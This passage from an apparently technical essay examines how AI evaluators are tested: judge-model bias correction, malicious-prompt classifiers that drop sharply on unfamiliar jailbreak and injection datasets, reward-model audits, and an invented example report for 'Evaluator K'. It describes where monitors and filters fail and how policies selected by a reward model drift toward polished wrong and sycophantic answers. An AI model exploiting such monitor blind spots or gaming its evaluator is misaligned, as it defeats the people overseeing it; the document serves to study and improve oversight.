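Differences between policies can cause the same failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judges to compare the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the estimated gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and neither confidence interval included zero.

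Both judges were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler did not identify the cause, so the gap is not evidence of any particular shortcut. Calibrating on each model's own answers, with a method that relies less on a weak judge, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

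No correction can help if the evaluator flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the evaluator's error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a transaction agent and reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

A developer could correct the rates for polished and plain outputs separately, but the estimate for polished ones would be noisy. In the example, the denominator for polished outputs is 0.40 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.35, so any error in the flagged share becomes almost three times as large. It may be better to have people label a random sample of current outputs. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data. For all seven, estimating the win rate directly from human labels was more precise than using the same number of labels to calibrate the judge. A direct estimate also doesn't depend on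 an old mixture. However, a random sample contains few examples of a rare failure.

### Malicious-prompt classifiers on unfamiliar data

Classifiers that detect malicious prompts have the same testing problem, though they check inputs instead of outputs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations, using 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safety training), injected instructions and ordinary prompts.

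Standard cross-validation mixes all the datasets and tests on items the classifier has not seen. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

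Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. For those eleven, recognizing the dataset is a perfect shortcut under cross-validation, and the conflict share is zero. The shortcut was easy to learn, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6 percent accuracy. But it may not explain the whole drop. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a gap, and removing 14 features that Fomin identified as shortcuts hardly changed the AUC. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a type of attack, which makes the test harder for any classifier.

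The average again hid large differences. On left-out datasets, the Llama classifier was 81.8 percent accurate overall. It caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in one dataset of injected instructions but only 42.8 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Its false-alarm rate was 0.4 percent on one set of ordinary questions and 17.4 percent on business emails. Existing detectors also had very different strengths:

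| | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Fomin's classifier, strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information caught | 100.0% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| False alarms on benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Two other detectors show why reporting only one error rate is not enough. One, from Deepset, caught 99.8 percent of attacks but flagged 82.4 percent of benign prompts. The other, from ProtectAI, had a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent but caught no harmful requests and only 8 percent of indirect injections. A prompt-injection detector is arguably not meant to catch harmful requests, but it is meant to catch indirect injections.

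An overall false-alarm rate can also hide much higher rates on some kinds of input. Fomin asked Llama to judge prompts directly, using four sets of instructions. With one set, Llama caught 93 percent of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 18.9 percent. But it flagged 91.1 percent of the benign emails from one of the injection datasets, so it barely distinguished attacks from ordinary messages on emails like these.

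### Published advice

Chen and colleagues end their audit of evaluator benchmarks with six recommendations:

1. Explain how each label was obtained, especially if it follows from how the response was generated.
2. Report the surface-only baseline alongside the evaluator's score.
3. Report the human ceiling with an interval, and the validation power (the ceiling minus the baseline).
4. Report what the surface predictors score when the labels are shuffled.
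5. Test the evaluator with edits that should change its verdict and edits that should not.
6. Release the record of how each response was generated, so that others can repeat the audit.

This is good advice for checking whether a benchmark can measure judgement at all, but it doesn't cover reporting the conflict share in actual use or testing a policy that the evaluator has helped select or train. Fiedler's checklist fills another gap with recommendations to report sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals, separately for each policy under comparison, and to make weaker claims when those figures look bad.

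Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim to have removed a bias from a reward model test the effects on policies, using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families. The researchers should report the change in true quality and, at a minimum, changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the scale of the reward model's scores before and after the correction, which accuracy does not measure. Most of this advice applies to any evaluator used for selection or training.

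Their own measurements show why tracking several features together makes sense. They analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts in an existing Reddit dataset. Other users had judged the posters to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favor sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment. Even a test that follows all of their advice can only rule out shifts in the features it measures.

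Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, offer a statistical test for reliance on surface features. They make ten kinds of change to prompts or responses, such as adding typos or a stray web link, replacing words with synonyms, lengthening answers and translating them. For each preference pair, they record how much the change lowers the probability that the reward model gives to the correct response. Call this drop $\Delta$. The effect size is the average drop divided by its standard deviation:

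$$e = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta)}$$

A sign-flip test checks whether the drop could be due to chance. It randomly reverses the signs of the individual drops, recalculates the test statistic (the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs), and repeats this $B$ times. If $k$ of the results are at least as large as the original statistic, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Running ten tests per reward model at the 5 percent level would produce an average of one false finding for every two unaffected models, so the procedure also limits the expected share of findings that are false. A reward model fails only if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a margin set in advance.

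On RM-Bench's chat pairs, 22 of 26 reward models lost confidence significantly after at least one type of change. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a high Hard score on RM-Bench, became more confident when answers were longer or had more Markdown. But its effect sizes for synonyms (0.45) and translation (0.55) were among the larger ones in the study. Passing a test for length and formatting is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles other changes in wording. The synonym result is somewhat uncertain because the correct and wrong answers in this part of RM-Bench can differ by a single word, so replacing key words may obscure the error.

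Zang and colleagues then trained two policies with each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, one in an ordinary setting and one with similar changes added to the prompts and responses. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse its second policy did against its first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. The result also concerns robustness to the kinds of change the audit tested, so it doesn't show that the audit predicts a policy's overall quality.

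### Which figure should come first

One reason to report accuracy on expected use first is that it helps predict how many bad outputs will get through. A developer who wants to filter a fixed dataset can label a random sample, measure both error rates and predict the results for the rest. Worst-group accuracy would be a poor guide if the worst group made up one output in 10,000. For oversight, developers should report the expected number of misses and false alarms, because when bad outputs are rare, accuracy can be high even if the evaluator misses most of them. Developers monitoring a changing policy also need to label new samples regularly.

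Worst-group accuracy suits cases where the mixture is unknown or where somebody may change it. A user trying to get past a malicious-prompt filter will try different attacks until one works, so good performance on common attacks offers little protection. For oversight, the most useful version reports the lowest catch rate across the named types of bad output and the highest false-alarm rate across the types of good output. Without the false-alarm rate, an evaluator could get a perfect result by flagging everything.

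Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how well each group's test works. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on five types of ethical question. INF-ORM-70B scored about 70 percent overall but only 39.4 percent on properly matched pairs of commonsense questions. It scored 99.6 percent on the same pairs once the prompt stated the task, so anyone who had rejected the model for its worst-group accuracy would have been misled by a badly worded test. Even with good tests, worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody has named, and an attacker can look for the hardest cases within a group.

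The strictest position is that developers should publish no accuracy figure without downstream tests. The best argument for it is a theorem by Lamparth and colleagues, which shows that identical results on a fixed test set are compatible with either a better or a worse policy. This position makes sense for reward models used for reinforcement learning or for choosing among many responses, where the evaluator helps determine which errors occur. But downstream tests are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another policy. They also need a trustworthy measure of quality. If that measure comes from another judge with the same preference for polished answers, the test can wrongly show an improvement.

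Accuracy is worth reporting before those tests are finished, because error rates by type take little work to measure and a low catch rate on polished errors is a good reason not to start an expensive training run. For an evaluator used in oversight, the report should start with the lowest catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because missed errors matter most and the mixture rarely stays fixed. Expected misses and false alarms should come next. If the evaluator will also select or train a policy, downstream results should be required first.

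### An example report

The following report is for an invented reward model, Evaluator K. Its developer wants to use it to flag wrong answers from a question-answering assistant, and perhaps to choose the best of 16 answers. The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent Wilson intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,600 answers: 400 each of plain wrong, polished wrong, plain right and polished right |
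| Labels | Two subject experts, who did not know which model wrote each answer |
| First named shortcut | "Polished answers are right" (polished: over 200 words, with headings or lists) |
| Lowest catch rate | 40% of polished wrong answers (35.3–44.9) |
| Catch rate, plain wrong answers | 95% (92.4–96.7) |
| False alarms, plain right answers | 10% (7.4–13.3) |
| False alarms, polished right answers | 2% (1.0–3.9) |
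| Conflict share | 0.50 in the test; 0.29 in a random sample of 2,000 answers from actual use |
| Aligned accuracy in the test | 96.5% (95.0–97.6) |
| Conflict accuracy in the test | 65.0% (61.6–68.2) |
| Second named shortcut | "Answers that agree with the user are right" |
| Catch rate, wrong answers that repeat the user's mistake | 71% (64.4–76.8); 84% (78.3–88.4) for the same answers with the mistake removed from the prompt |
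| Surface-only baseline | 58%; 50% with shuffled labels |
| Human ceiling | 93% (90.1–95.1) on 400 answers; reviewers caught 88% (80.2–93.0) of the polished wrong ones |
| Label audit | A third expert checked all 800 conflict items and 200 aligned ones, and replaced 31 and 2 mislabeled items before the test |
| Expected use | 10% of answers are wrong, and a fifth of those are polished; catch rate 84%, false-alarm rate 4.4% |

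At these rates, Evaluator K would be 94.4 percent accurate in actual use, compared with 90 percent for an evaluator that flagged nothing. Out of 10,000 answers, 1,000 would be wrong, and Evaluator K would miss 160 of them. Polished answers would make up 20 percent of the wrong answers but 75 percent of the missed ones.

Conflict accuracy in actual use would be about 87 percent, compared with 65 percent in the test. Most natural conflict items here are right answers that look plain, and Evaluator K handles those fairly well. Its main weakness shows up only in the catch rate for polished wrong answers. Human reviewers caught 88 percent of those answers, so difficulty doesn't explain the weakness.

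The developer also had Evaluator K choose among 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, using two policies from different model families. People then checked the selected answers and, for comparison, a random answer to each prompt:

| | Policy A, random | Policy A, best of 16 | Policy B, random | Policy B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wrong answers | 80 | 23 | 83 | 32 |
| Polished wrong answers | 20 | 37 | 27 | 128 |
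| All wrong answers | 100 | 60 | 110 | 160 |
| Mean words | 240 | 290 | 250 | 370 |
| Answers stating high confidence | 58% | 61% | 55% | 74% |
| Answers repeating a user's mistake | 6% | 7% | 6% | 11% |

Selecting answers with evaluator K reduced the number of wrong answers from policy A by 40 percent but increased it by 45 percent for policy B. K removed most of the plain errors in both cases. But policy B wrote more wrong answers that were polished enough for K to rate highly, so K selected these more often.

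These results support using Evaluator K to flag plain errors, provided that people also check a sample of the polished answers it passes. They also support using it to select answers from policy A, but not from policy B. Even for policy A, the developer should use a different evaluator to check the selected answers. At the test rates, Evaluator K would catch about 61 percent of the 60 remaining errors, but it has already ranked each of those answers above 15 others, so it would probably catch far fewer.
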